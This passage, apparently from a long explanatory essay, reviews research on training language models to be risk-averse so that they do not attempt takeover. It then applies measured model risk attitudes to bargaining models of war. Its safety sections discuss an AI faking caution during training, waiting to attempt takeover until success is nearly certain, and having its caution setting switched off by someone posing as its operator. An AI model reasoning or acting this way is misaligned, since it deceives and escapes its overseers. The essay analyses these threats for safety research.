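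On pairs that the models hadn't seen in training, the estimates of β were 0.004560 and 0.000087. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors, the targets are about 3.5 and 4 standard errors from the estimates. These differences are too small to affect most choices. The original model had a β of about 0.009, so both trained versions became bolder. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method can make a model more cautious.

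Training also removed most of the remaining bias towards a label when the two portfolios were identical. However, the version with the higher target became more sensitive to an irrelevant third portfolio, and its score on that test fell from 0.920 to 0.800. The test pairs had the same format as the training pairs, so these results show precise control over one kind of choice, but not that the model would weigh a contract or a plan in the same way.

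### Steering without retraining

*Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour without changing its trained parameters. Researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, then push the activity in that direction while the model answers.

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* builds a direction from two contrasting lists of words, a risky list with words such as "gamble", "danger" and "volatility", and a safe list with words such as "certainty", "refuge" and "prudence". Because "loss" is on the risky list and "gain" is on the safe one, the direction might partly represent good and bad outcomes instead of uncertainty.

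The word "risk" is similarly confusing in the names of some training methods. Machine-learning researchers have used "risk-averse fine-tuning" for training that makes a model's rare, very bad outputs, such as toxic replies, less common. Such training might make a model safer to talk to, but the model could still have any attitude to lotteries.

### From small gambles to enormous ones

Thornley and MacAskill propose training AIs on gambles with real payments. In one method, the AI chooses between options such as a certain $4 and a 50% chance of $10. Developers reward the choice that fits the target curve, run the lottery and let the AI spend the winnings. Another method ties the AI's pay to its rewards on ordinary training tasks. Developers can afford only small stakes in both methods, but the AI has to remain cautious even when it could gain control of the world.

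In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose like an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) in low-stakes hypothetical gambles, then tested it on gambles up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would prefer the option called "Cooperate", but "Rebel" had the higher expected value.

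Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe the training data for three of the methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from 1,000 questions with worked answers. Tie training replaces 300 of those questions with ones where two or three options are tied for best. In direct preference optimisation, the model is trained on 600 pairs of answers to prefer the CARA choice to the one with the highest expected value.

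The table gives the share of astronomical-stakes questions on which Qwen3-8B chose to cooperate. The figures in the conference page's abstract for *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* differ slightly from those in the July 2026 abstract.

| Method | July abstract | Conference page |
|---|---|---|
| No risk training | 2% | 2.45% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70% | 65% |
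| Tie training | 70% | 67% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 52% | 46% |
| Activation steering | 39% | no rate given |

Low-stakes training affects high-stakes choices. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, although steering worked better on Llama than on Qwen or Gemma. Even so, the best-trained version of Qwen3-8B chose to rebel about 30 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

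They also trained a *reward model*, which scores answers and can guide the training of other models. It scored risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6 percent of comparisons. But recognising the right answer is easier than choosing it, so this result is only weak evidence of how a model trained with those scores would behave.

The result is less demanding than the huge range of stakes makes it sound. In one medium-stakes question from the benchmark, the cautious option has a 14 percent chance of losing 70,000 dollars and an 86 percent chance of gaining 28,000. The other option has a 22 percent chance of the same loss and a 78 percent chance of gaining 890,000. For a CARA agent with α at 0.01, losing 70,000 dollars is so bad that only the probability of the loss matters. A model can therefore answer correctly by comparing the two chances of loss, 14 and 22 percent, which would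 be no harder with far larger prizes.

A simple rule like this might be enough for the safety proposal, since Thornley and MacAskill ask only for a general tendency to prefer modest but likely payments. But a model could follow the rule without having learned a particular value of α, which a bargaining calculation would need.

### Describing a character

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach the attitude as part of a model's character. They wrote a *constitution*, a list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and included the CARA formula with α at 0.01. They then trained two Qwen and two Gemma models, ranging from 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as if this text were in their prompt.

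Each model served as the student, and an unchanged copy of it with the constitution in its prompt served as the teacher. The student wrote replies to 960 open-ended situations, on subjects from personal finance to charitable grants, without seeing the constitution. Training made the student more likely to produce words to which the teacher gave a high probability. None of the situations offered a choice between two options with stated probabilities, so the format of the main test was new to the student.

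All four models followed the constitution when it was in the prompt. After training, the Gemma students came close to their teachers, but the Qwen students improved much less on the main test. The Gemma models changed little until they had trained on about two million tokens. Statements about what the model is worked better than instructions about what to do in a situation. Adding worked examples of gambles usually made the results worse.

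The researchers then changed the format of the test in four ways. They hid the decision inside a longer piece of work, required the model to act through a software tool, replaced the probabilities with words such as "likely", or asked the model to divide a budget instead of choosing from a menu. On average across these changes, the best character-trained Qwen students made the CARA choice 90 and 95 percent of the time. Models trained on worked gambles or on pairs of answers made it only 46–57 percent of the time. When asked to divide a budget, these models often put all of it into the gamble, so their caution seems to have depended partly on seeing a menu.

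For the Gemma models, the older methods did at least as well as character training on the changed formats. The comparison also slightly favours character training, because Dhoot and colleagues chose the best of twelve character-trained students for each model but ran each of the other methods only once.

Differences in instructions may be part of the reason the Qwen students did poorly on the main test but very well on the changed formats. The constitution calls for the model to write out its calculation before choosing, but the main test required it to return only the label of its choice. The changed formats did not have this requirement.

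Dhoot and colleagues also tested for too much caution, using gambles that a CARA agent with α = 0.01 should accept and a CARA agent with α = 0.1 should refuse. The larger Gemma student was too cautious on every one. It also answered without calculating, although its constitution required it to calculate and never to turn down a plainly good bet. It seems to have learned to be cautious in general rather than to follow the CARA utility curve.

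In the Gemma models, caution also carried over to other goods, strongly to hours of computing time but more weakly to lives saved and to a user's money. The weaker transfer isn't necessarily a failure, because under the constitution the model should be cautious only with its own resources and should follow a user's preferences when handling the user's. A model that learned this perfectly might lose points on the benchmark for taking risks with a user's money.

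The largest consistent side effect, seen in all four models, was a stronger preference for *myopic reward*, meaning a smaller reward now over a larger one later. This complicates the proposal because Thornley and MacAskill would defer some payments until people can judge the AI's work. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, 394 dollars now is worth about 633 dollars in five years. At 50 percent, the later payment would have to be about 3,000 dollars, which is still affordable. But a model that puts almost no value on later rewards might not respond to deferred payment at all.

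### Waiting until takeover is safe

Suppose an AI with α at 0.01 is certain to receive payments worth $800. Its utility from cooperating is 0.9997, so it will attempt a takeover only if it thinks the chance of success is above 99.97 percent. This strongly protects against reckless attempts but offers almost no protection against an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning. A risk-averse AI might wait until it has that much power, whereas a risk-neutral one might try earlier and fail, which would at least alert people to the danger.

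Thornley and MacAskill accept that payment won't restrain an AI that is certain of success. They reply that less powerful AIs will probably come first, and that people could buy valuable things from them in the meantime. For example, people could pay an AI to reveal its real goals, with money it can spend on those goals, or to help make later systems safe.

People disagree mainly about how much these deals would achieve. An AI's odd purchases in a laboratory would probably alarm fewer people than a failed takeover, but an attempted takeover might succeed. If the deals don't help people make stronger AIs safe, the proposal only delays the danger.

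### Rival offers and threats

If a small payment can win an AI's cooperation, someone else might offer it more. Thornley and MacAskill reply that risk-averse AIs care more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. Such an AI will prefer a 51 percent chance of getting 394 dollars from its developers to a 50 percent chance of getting the universe from an outsider. Developers can build a record of keeping promises, while an outsider's offer might be a trick or a test.

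This reply doesn't work against threats, because CARA utility has an upper limit for gains but no lower limit for losses. With α at 0.01, an agent would pay up to about $276 to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing $500, although the expected loss is only $50, and about $540 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000. An outsider with little credibility could therefore get a lot by threatening such an agent.

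Keeping the AI's wealth small would limit how much money anyone could threaten to take from it, but someone could still threaten other things it cares about. Training an AI to be cautious might therefore make it both safer for its developers and easier for others to exploit. The benchmark gambles don't test this, because none of them involves a threat meant to influence the model.

### Usefulness

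Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI this cautious could still be useful for running a business or doing research, because it need only be cautious about its own resources. Hedge fund traders, for example, are usually cautious with their own wealth, but funds already pay them in ways that encourage them to take more risks with the fund's money. A flattening utility curve also doesn't mean that an AI will work less hard as it gets richer, because the curve describes its choices between gambles, not its effort.

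They also think payment could make a misaligned AI more useful. Suppose solving a safety research problem would reduce the AI's chance of a successful takeover from 50 percent to 49 percent. A risk-neutral AI would demand almost 2 percent of the universe in return for doing the work honestly, while their example AI would do it for $1.99. If nobody can yet judge the work, people could audit parts of it or promise to pay later.

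This defence relies on models distinguishing their own resources from other people's. Current models don't do this in the way the proposal needs. Several that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were more cautious when acting for a human than for themselves, whereas a hedge fund wants the opposite from a trader. The constitution that Dhoot and colleagues used states the right distinction, but training may not reliably teach it to the model.

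The problem is harder when the AI cares deeply about the world. A risk-averse AI that wanted only to maximise human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because following it would slightly raise the chance of a terrible future. Thornley and MacAskill say that payment would reduce this problem but not remove it, and they advise companies not to combine CARA with unconstrained welfare maximisation.

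### Whether the training would generalise

Nobody can safely train an AI on a real chance to take over the world. An AI that already had ambitious goals might also fake caution in training so that developers would deploy it. In that case, its choices between small gambles would show only that it knew which answers the developers wanted.

Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is more likely to generalise than many other traits, because the utility curve is simple, developers can check each choice exactly, and the AI may learn caution before it becomes capable of deceiving them. They cite an experiment in which 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. They add that training need not be precise, since AIs with many different goals and degrees of caution would accept payment. They acknowledge that these arguments are speculative.

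The evidence supports a limited version of this claim. Zhang and colleagues showed that caution can carry over to much larger hypothetical sums, and Dhoot and colleagues showed that it can persist in some models when the format changes. But both groups explicitly asked the models to make a decision about risk. A takeover would probably begin with many smaller decisions that don't look like gambles, and the model would have to judge the odds for itself.

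### How long a trained attitude lasts

The results from Buchanan and Foster, Zhang and colleagues, and Dhoot and colleagues all describe models at the end of their risk training. They don't show whether the trained attitude would survive further training on something else. This gap is important because developers regularly retrain models to improve their coding, reasoning or conversation.

A risk attitude trained into a model may well change with further training. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned models on a small set of ethics questions, and this also changed how the models gambled. If so little training can make a model cautious, a little more may undo that caution. Training on mathematical reasoning is an obvious candidate because it tends to make models follow expected value more closely, the behaviour CARA training tries to replace. Researchers could test this by training a CARA-trained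 model on mathematics and then repeating the gambles.

It is also unclear how well a trained risk attitude would resist prompts that ask for a different one. The Mistral model that Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned ignored such prompts in the betting task, but it may have become worse at following instructions, and the fine-tuning didn't target a particular level of caution. Dhoot and colleagues cite earlier work in which characters learned from a constitution resisted adversarial prompts better than characters that existed only in a prompt, but that work concerned characters in general, not risk attitudes in particular.

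Dhoot and colleagues didn't test their own models against prompts that encouraged more risk. Their constitution calls α "a setting rather than a fixed fact about me" and tells the model to use a different value if its developer or operator specifies one. A business might want this flexibility, but it weakens the failsafe, because anyone who could pose as the operator might be able to switch off the model's caution.

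An AI might also decide to change its own risk attitude. Preferring a 51 percent chance of 394 dollars to a 50 percent chance of the universe looks like a mistake to many people, and a reflective AI might come to agree. Thornley and MacAskill reply that CARA preferences are consistent. An agent with these preferences maximises expected utility, so nobody can lead it through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.

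Repeating a gamble doesn't make a CARA agent more willing to take it either. Under many kinds of risk aversion, an agent that refuses one favourable gamble would accept a thousand of them, because the wins and losses tend to even out. Under CARA, the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up, which is consistent but makes the agent's preferences look even stranger. A thousand flips for 100 dollars each are worth about 38,000 dollars to the example agent, so it would rather have a sure 40,000, even though the flips would pay 50,000 on average and have less than one chance in a billion of paying under 40,000.

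The same property matters if an AI thinks its copies will all make the same choice. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so one gamble can seem like many. Dhoot and colleagues worry that this could make a risk-averse AI more risk-neutral, and they welcome the fact that their trained models agreed with the theory slightly less. Thornley and MacAskill say that an exact CARA agent wouldn't be affected. But a real model can only approximate CARA, and the larger Gemma student's approximation was rough.

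Consistency also doesn't prove that an AI would keep its preferences if it could change them. It removes some reasons for change, but a model might still prefer an attitude that its users seem to admire or that it finds easier to justify. Dhoot and colleagues didn't let their models choose their own future attitude. A simple test would be to let a trained model choose its own α, or the examples for its next round of training, and then measure its choices between gambles again.

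## How risk attitudes change acceptable settlements and the size of demands

In the bargaining model of war, a language model's risk attitude affects how it compares a sure share of the disputed good with the gamble of fighting for all of it, regardless of how it acquired that attitude. The more a party dislikes the gamble, the smaller the share it will accept. Its risk attitude also affects how much it will demand when it doesn't know what the other side would accept.

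### Reservation shares on a power curve

*Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a mathematics lecture that builds on Fearon's model, uses power utility for both parties, so A gets a utility of x^r from a share x and B gets (1 − x)^r from the rest. It counts the costs of war as losses of utility.

Counting costs this way keeps the algebra short. The whole good has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0 whatever r is, so A's expected utility from war is always p − cA. A prefers a share x to war if x^r is greater than p − cA, which makes its reservation share

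(p − cA)^(1/r).

By the same reasoning, B needs at least (1 − p − cB)^(1/r) for itself, so the most it will let A have is

1 − (1 − p − cB)^(1/r).

With even odds and costs of 0.1 each, war gives each party a utility of 0.4. If r is 0.5, A needs 0.16 of the good to get the same utility, because the square root of 0.16 is 0.4. If r is 2, A needs about 0.63, because 0.63 squared is about 0.4.

| r for both parties | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Width of the range |
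|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 | no range |

The range disappears when each party needs exactly half the good to match its utility from war. This happens when r is about 1.32, where 0.5^r equals 0.4. Above that value, the two reservation shares add up to more than the whole good, so no division can satisfy both parties.

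The value of 1.32 depends on the costs of war. If war cost each side 0.2, the range would last until r reached about 1.74, but if it cost only 0.01, the range would disappear at about 1.03. Mild risk acceptance is therefore dangerous mainly when the costs of war are low. In the lecture's example, A has a 0.4 chance of winning and the costs are 0.2 each. Two parties with r = 1.5 can agree on any share for A between about 0.34 and 0.46, but with r = 2, they can't agree on any share.

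The two parties can have different risk attitudes. With even odds and costs of 0.1, an A with r = 2 can't reach a deal with a risk-neutral B, because A needs at least 0.63 of the good and B will concede at most 0.60. If B instead has r = 0.5, both would accept any split that gives A between 0.63 and 0.84. So a cautious party can make peace possible with a risk-acceptant one, but in this example it would get at most 0.37 of the good.

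Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which discusses disputes between future AI systems as generally capable as people, lists risk-seeking as one of several "conflict-prone preferences". Another is spite, which makes war less bad for a party because it values the harm to its opponent. Clifton thinks these preferences are unlikely to be strong enough to rule out every deal. They are more likely, in Clifton's view, to shrink the range of acceptable deals, so that other problems, such as private information, more easily lead to a fight.

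### From tokens to shares

We can put measured attitudes into the model without assuming a power curve. If A and B are equally likely to win and we ignore the costs of war, fighting for the whole good is the same gamble as flipping a coin for 20 tokens or nothing, except that the prize is the good. An agent that values the coin flip at 8 tokens, or 0.40 of the prize, would value the war at 0.40 of the good, provided it has the same attitude to risk over the good as over tokens.

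For this conversion it is easier to measure costs in units of the good, so that a cost of 0.1 is as bad as losing a tenth of it. Subtracting the cost from the value of the gamble gives A's reservation share:

p − (A's risk premium) − cA.

B will let A have up to p plus B's premium and cost, so the bargaining range is as wide as both sides' costs and premiums combined. This arithmetic is exact under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), where paying a sure cost doesn't change the premium, and approximate under other utility functions.

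When Claude Opus 5 chose for a human, its risk premium was 1.52 tokens out of 20, or 0.076 of the prize, measured from the neutral score of 9.5. With costs of 0.1, Opus 5 would accept a share as low as 0.324. Two such negotiators would have a range of acceptable settlements from 0.324 to 0.676, about 0.35 wide, compared with 0.20 for two risk-neutral negotiators.

The table applies the same calculation to pairs of identical models, with even odds and costs of 0.1 each.

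| Both parties choose like | Value of the 20-token flip | Bargaining range for A's share | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for anyone | 9.50 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5, for itself | 9.10 | 0.38–0.62 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5, for a human | 7.98 | 0.32–0.68 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K3, for a human | 7.76 | 0.31–0.69 | 0.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, for itself | 10.44 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.11 |

The rows for a human are probably more relevant to a model that negotiates on someone's behalf. By comparison, two people as cautious as the typical participant in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment would have a range from 0.26 to 0.74.

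Llama 4 Maverick is the only model in the table that looks risk-acceptant, and its range of acceptable settlements is about half as wide as the neutral one. If war cost each side less than 0.047, two Mavericks would have no settlement that both accept. But if we instead convert Maverick's cautious answer on the 400-dollar coin flip, which it valued at about 123 dollars, two Mavericks would have a range from 0.21 to 0.79, wider than the typical human pair's. The result can therefore depend heavily on which lottery we convert.

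How we count the costs matters less. Fitting a power curve to Opus 5's caution gives an r of about 0.81. With that value and costs in utility, the earlier formula gives a range from 0.32 to 0.68, almost the same as before.

Other choices in the measurement make a larger difference. Measuring the premium from 10 tokens rather than 9.5 would add 0.025 per side, widening the range to about 0.40 for two Opus 5 negotiators and to 0.25 for two neutral models. Opus 5's answers under two layouts differ by 1.46 tokens, or 0.073 of the prize, which is nearly as much as the whole premium. The range of 0.35 is therefore better treated as evidence that the range is somewhat wider than for neutral models, not as a prediction about any particular offer.

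The range of acceptable settlements also depends on the stakes. At the largest stakes tested, a coin flip paid 5 million or 15 million dollars, which is the same as a certain 5 million plus a flip for 10 million or nothing. Claude Sonnet 5 valued the whole gamble at about 7.6 million dollars, so under CARA it would value the flip for 10 million or nothing at about 2.6 million. In a dispute over a good worth 10 million, two such negotiators would have a range from 0.16 to 0.84. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is risk-neutral over 20 tokens, valued the large gamble at about 8 percent below its expected value, and two copies of it would have a range about 0.36 wide.

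These last figures are rough because Sonnet 5 doesn't closely follow CARA. A CARA agent that cautious about millions would be almost exactly neutral about 10 dollars, where Sonnet 5 already gave up 10 percent. Still, a model's neutrality over small sums is evidently a poor reason to assume that the range of acceptable settlements has its risk-neutral width when the prize is large.

The token flip also tests only even odds. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the power curve with r = 0.81 would give a settlement range about 0.30 wide instead of 0.36. Probability weighting could change the range further, since an agent that overweights small chances might be willing to gamble when it is the weaker party, which a flip at even odds can't reveal.

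### One demand and an unknown cost

A wider range of acceptable settlements doesn't guarantee peace if A doesn't know B's cost of war. In Fearon's game, where A demands a share x and B accepts or fights, A's risk attitude affects how much risk of war it takes. Suppose each side is equally likely to win, B is risk-neutral, and A knows only that B's cost, c, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.4. A's cost is 0.1, so its utility from war is 0.4.

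B gets 1 − x by accepting and 0.5 − c by fighting, so it fights if c is less than x − 0.5. For a demand between 0.5 and 0.9, the probability of war is therefore

q = (x − 0.5)/0.4,

and A's expected utility is

(1 − q) × x^r + q × 0.4.

Every kind of B accepts a demand of 0.5, so A has no reason to ask for less. To see whether it should ask for more, multiply the expected utility by 0.4, which doesn't change the best demand. A then wants to maximise

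(0.9 − x) × x^r + 0.4 × (x − 0.5).

For a risk-neutral A, the slope of this expression is 1.3 − 2x. It reaches zero at x = 0.65, where the probability of war is 0.15/0.4, or 37.5 percent.

If r is 2, the slope is 0.4 + 1.8x − 3x². It reaches zero when x is about 0.773, so B fights about 68 percent of the time.

If r is 0.5, the slope is about −0.024 at x = 0.5 and becomes more negative as x rises. A therefore demands exactly 0.5, and there is no war.

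| A's attitude | Best demand | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0% |
| r = 0.81 (Opus 5 choosing for a human) | 0.60 | 26% |
| r = 1 | 0.65 | 37.5% |
| r = 2 | 0.77 | 68% |

A small increase in A's demand, from 0.50 to 0.51, shows why. It creates a 2.5 percent chance of war. A risk-neutral A would usually gain 0.01 and occasionally lose 0.10, so the increase is worthwhile. For an A with r = 0.5, the extra share adds only 0.007 to a utility of 0.707, while war would lower that utility by 0.307. Weighted by probability, the loss is slightly larger than the gain. An A with r = 2 prefers war, which has a utility of 0.4, to half the good, which has a utility of only 0.25, so the risk of war does not deter it from asking for more.

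The wars in the last row have two causes. An A with r = 2 needs at least 0.632 of the good, and B will concede that much only if its cost of war is above 0.132. In about 33 percent of cases, therefore, no deal exists that both would prefer to war. In another 35 percent, a deal exists but A demands too much. When A is risk-neutral or risk-averse, every war happens because A demands too much.

A risk-neutral A can be just as cautious if war would cost it enough. Fearon's general solution implies that a risk-neutral A in this game would demand a safe 0.5 only if war cost it 0.4 or more. An A with r = 0.5 makes the same demand when war costs it 0.1. Someone who watched A make cautious demands couldn't tell whether it disliked risk or expected war to be very costly.

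A's demand and the risk of war also depend on the range of costs A thinks B might have. In the lecture's version, B's cost can be anywhere between 0 and 1. A risk-neutral A with the same cost and odds as before would then demand 0.95, with a 45 percent chance of war. A can therefore take a similar risk either because it is bolder or because it is more uncertain about B's cost.

Baliga and Sjöström describe choosing a demand as a trade-off between risk and reward, and cite the historian Geoffrey Blainey for examples. Frederick the Great invaded Austrian Silesia in 1740 and Joseph of Austria marched into southern Bavaria in 1778, both apparently believing they could take the territory without provoking a war. Both annexations led to fighting. In the model, such demands can be rational even when the person making them doesn't want the war that results, and people who like risk make larger demands.

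Much of the danger of war comes from letting one party make a final demand. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if both sides agree on the odds, an impartial mediator can propose a division in proportion to strength, here half each, and both will accept it whatever war would cost them. This still depends on risk attitudes, because A prefers half the good to war only if its r is below 1.32. A mediator could therefore prevent every war in the first three rows of the table, but not the wars that occur when A has r = 2.

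### Caution and worse terms

B's caution also reduces the risk of war, but it leaves B with a smaller share. Suppose A is neutral and knows that B has an r of 0.5, but still doesn't know B's cost, c. B accepts if the square root of its share is at least 0.5 − c. Even with a cost of zero, B would accept a quarter of the good, so A can demand 0.75 without risking war. A's best demand is about 0.77, which leads to war less than 5 percent of the time. The risk of war is much lower than with a neutral B, but B keeps only 0.23 of the good in a settlement instead of 0.35.

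This may not be limited to final demands. For bargaining in which neither party can dictate terms, John Nash proposed the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains in utility over what they would get if the talks failed. In the war example with known costs of 0.1, a risk-neutral A gains x − 0.4 from a settlement, and a B with r = 0.5 gains the square root of 1 − x, minus 0.4. The product is largest at x = 0.64, so B gets 0.36. B would get half if it were risk-neutral, and about 0.46 with the milder risk aversion fitted to Opus 5.

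Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981) proved that if one bargainer is more risk-averse than another over every possible lottery, the more risk-averse one gets worse terms against any given opponent. The result holds for Nash's solution and for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most utility each could hope for. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates these general theorems, which apply to bargaining over sure shares.

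Two equally cautious parties with equal odds and costs would still split the good in half under Nash's solution. Their caution widens the range of acceptable settlements without favouring either of them. If one party is more cautious than the other, the split favours the bolder one. Developers therefore have conflicting incentives, because peace is easier when both sides use cautious negotiators, but each side would like the other's negotiator to be the more cautious one.

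Rausser and Simon argue that the link between risk aversion and bad terms is less reliable than economists usually assume. They show that a bargainer can be more averse than someone else to almost every lottery, except those with a chance of very bad outcomes such as a breakdown of the talks, and still get better terms against every opponent. Nash's solution depends on how much a slightly larger share would add to a party's utility in proportion to the utility it already gets from the agreement. A party that is relatively willing to risk breakdown can hold out for more even if it is very cautious about choices between good outcomes.

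Some lottery tests are therefore more informative about bargaining than others. The flip for 20 tokens can pay nothing, but the large-stakes flips always paid at least half their expected value. Qwen3-8B looked risk-neutral in the large-stakes flips but always took the sure amount when a plain dollar flip might pay nothing. If its choices of the sure amount reflect its attitude to risk, it would probably get poor terms in bargaining.

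Risky agreements are also an exception. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that might leave a party worse off than if the talks had failed. The more risk-averse that party is, the better the terms must be before it will agree.

Suppose B can keep 0.2 of the good without any agreement, and a proposed agreement gives B a share y half the time and nothing the other half. A risk-neutral B needs y to be at least 0.40. A risk-averse B with r = 0.5 needs at least 0.80, because half the square root of 0.80 equals the square root of 0.20. B's caution gets B a better offer if A wants the agreement badly enough, but if A can't offer that much, they reach no agreement.

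Peace agreements often require one side to disarm or give up a strategic position first, which leaves it worse off than before if the other side breaks its promise, as the Finns feared in 1939. A more risk-averse government might need larger guarantees before it conceded anything. The same caution can therefore lead a party to reject a generous settlement it does not trust, even if it would accept a worse one that was reliable.

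### When the attitude itself is hidden

In the examples so far, A knows B's attitude to risk. If that attitude is private information, A's uncertainty about it can alone cause a war. Suppose the odds are even, everyone knows that war costs each side 0.1, and A is risk-neutral. B is equally likely to be risk-neutral or to have an r of 0.5. B will let A have up to 0.60 in the first case and up to 0.84 in the second.

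A can demand 0.60 and be sure of peace. If it demands 0.84, B accepts half the time and fights half the time, which gives A an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 0.62. A therefore demands 0.84 and risks war, even though the two sides agree about the odds and know each other's costs.

A has less reason to risk a large demand when the kinds of B differ less in their attitudes to risk. If the cautious kind had the attitude of Opus 5 choosing for a human, it would accept a demand of at most 0.676. A would risk that demand only if it thought the chance of facing the cautious kind was above about 72 percent, compared with 45 percent in the first example.

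B can't solve the problem by describing itself, because a cautious B would claim to be neutral. Fearon proves a similar result for hidden costs. In his model, B can announce anything it likes before A makes its demand, but A makes the same demand whatever B announces, as long as A doesn't choose its demands at random. The risk of war stays the same too. The argument should also apply to hidden attitudes, because A cares only about the largest demand that each kind of B would accept.

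A could also learn B's risk attitude from evidence it can check, instead of relying on B's announcement. Clifton suggests that advanced AI systems might let their counterparts inspect copies of them. A much simpler version is already possible with open-weight models, which anyone can download and test on thousands of lotteries. If A measured B's attitude accurately, it could choose the largest demand that B would accept, and the war in the example would not happen.

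But a cautious B would lose any advantage it had from being mistaken for a neutral one. A neutral B would gain nothing from being tested in this game, because A's demand of 0.60 leaves it with the same 0.40 it expects from war, and A gets the whole benefit of peace. Both kinds of B might therefore refuse to be tested unless they got something in return.

Testing would also have to cover the model in its negotiating role, with the instructions and tools it would have there. Because Opus 5 is sensitive to layout, an opponent with access to the model might look for the presentation that makes it most willing to concede, and then make its offer in that form. No experiment described here has tried this, but a shift of 0.073 of the prize would be worth some effort to an opponent.

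Seeming bold is not always an advantage. Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* studies a war of attrition in which two people can produce something valuable together, but each initially demands more than half of it. They produce nothing until one gives in, and waiting leaves them less time to produce it. Waiting is a gamble that the other person will concede first, so more risk-averse people give in earlier.

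When bargainers wait for each other to concede, whether an opponent's caution helps depends on whether both sides come from the same population. If they do, an increase in some members' risk aversion makes concessions come earlier, and less cautious members benefit. If they come from two separate populations, greater caution in one makes the other worse off, the opposite of what Nash's solution would suggest. In equilibrium each side must be willing to wait, and a more cautious side will wait only if an early concession is more likely, so its opponents concede sooner.

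Osborne also considers a version in which people can choose their opening demands. He finds no equilibrium in which the two types in each population reveal themselves by making different demands, because the less cautious people would gain by pretending to be more cautious. His model is deliberately simple, with no offers between the two original demands, so it doesn't overturn the usual result. But it does show that to predict who will get the better terms, we need to know how the parties bargain as well as their risk attitudes.

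### When peace is the gamble

The calculations above treat a settlement as certain and war as a gamble, but if A fears an attack, waiting peacefully is a gamble too. Baliga and Sjöström describe how two sides that both prefer peace can end up fighting when striking first brings a military advantage. Each side worries that the other might be an aggressor. Those with the least to lose from war attack first out of fear, which gives more reluctant parties a reason to attack as well.

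Some historians think the powers went to war in 1914 because they feared that waiting would let an enemy strike a decisive blow, though others think Germany wanted to expand. Baliga and Sjöström explain preemptive attacks by fear and distrust, not by risk aversion. But risk attitudes can affect how much fear it takes to make a state attack.

Suppose A holds 0.6 of the good and will keep it if peace lasts. With probability q, B strikes first and A loses everything. A could instead strike now and secure 0.4 of the good for certain, perhaps by seizing a position that it can easily defend. Waiting gives A an expected utility of (1 − q) × 0.6^r, and striking gives it 0.4^r. A therefore strikes if q is greater than

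1 − (2/3)^r.

In this situation, caution makes A more likely to strike. A risk-neutral A strikes if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 33 percent. A cautious A with r = 0.5 strikes if the chance is above 18 percent, while a risk-seeking A with r = 2 strikes only if it is above 56 percent. At the caution fitted to Opus 5, the threshold is about 28 percent.

The result depends on the first strike being fairly safe. Suppose the strike starts an ordinary war for the whole good, which A wins with probability 0.7 at a utility cost of 0.1. Striking then has an expected utility of 0.6 whatever A's attitude to risk. If A waits, it expects B to attack with probability 0.25, and it would win that war with probability 0.3 at the same utility cost. Waiting therefore has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.6^r + 0.25 × 0.2. This is 0.50 if A is risk-neutral, so A strikes, but 0.63 if A is risk-averse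 with r = 0.5, so A waits.

We therefore can't predict from measured risk aversion alone whether a party will be slow to attack. We also need to know whether it sees attack or peace as the more uncertain choice. An alarming intelligence report could change which one a model sees as more uncertain without changing its risk attitude.

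## When both sides expect to win

In the examples so far, A and B agreed about A's chance of winning. Suppose instead that A puts its own chance of winning at pA, and B puts its own at pB. If both were right, the two numbers would add up to 1. When they add up to more than 1, the parties are *mutually optimistic*.

If A is risk-neutral, it wants at least pA − cA of the good. A risk-neutral B wants at least pB − cB for itself, so it will let A have at most 1 − pB + cB. A settlement that both prefer to war therefore exists only if

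pA − cA < 1 − pB + cB,

or, after rearranging,

pA + pB − 1 < cA + cB.

The left side is the amount by which the two parties' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, and the right side is the combined cost of war. In this model, the parties can still settle if they are both slightly too optimistic, as long as that excess is no larger than the combined cost. With costs of 0.1 each, two parties that both put their chances at 0.55 can settle. If both put their chances at 0.65, each needs at least 0.55 of the good to settle, and no division can give both that much.

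The two sides can still want more than the whole good between them when only one sees itself as the favourite. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.35 and B puts its own at 0.90, A wants 0.25 and B wants 0.80, which add up to 1.05.

Risk aversion makes the condition easier to meet, because the parties' risk premiums add to the costs on the right side. Each 0.01 of risk premium offsets 0.01 of excess confidence.

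### A game with two dice

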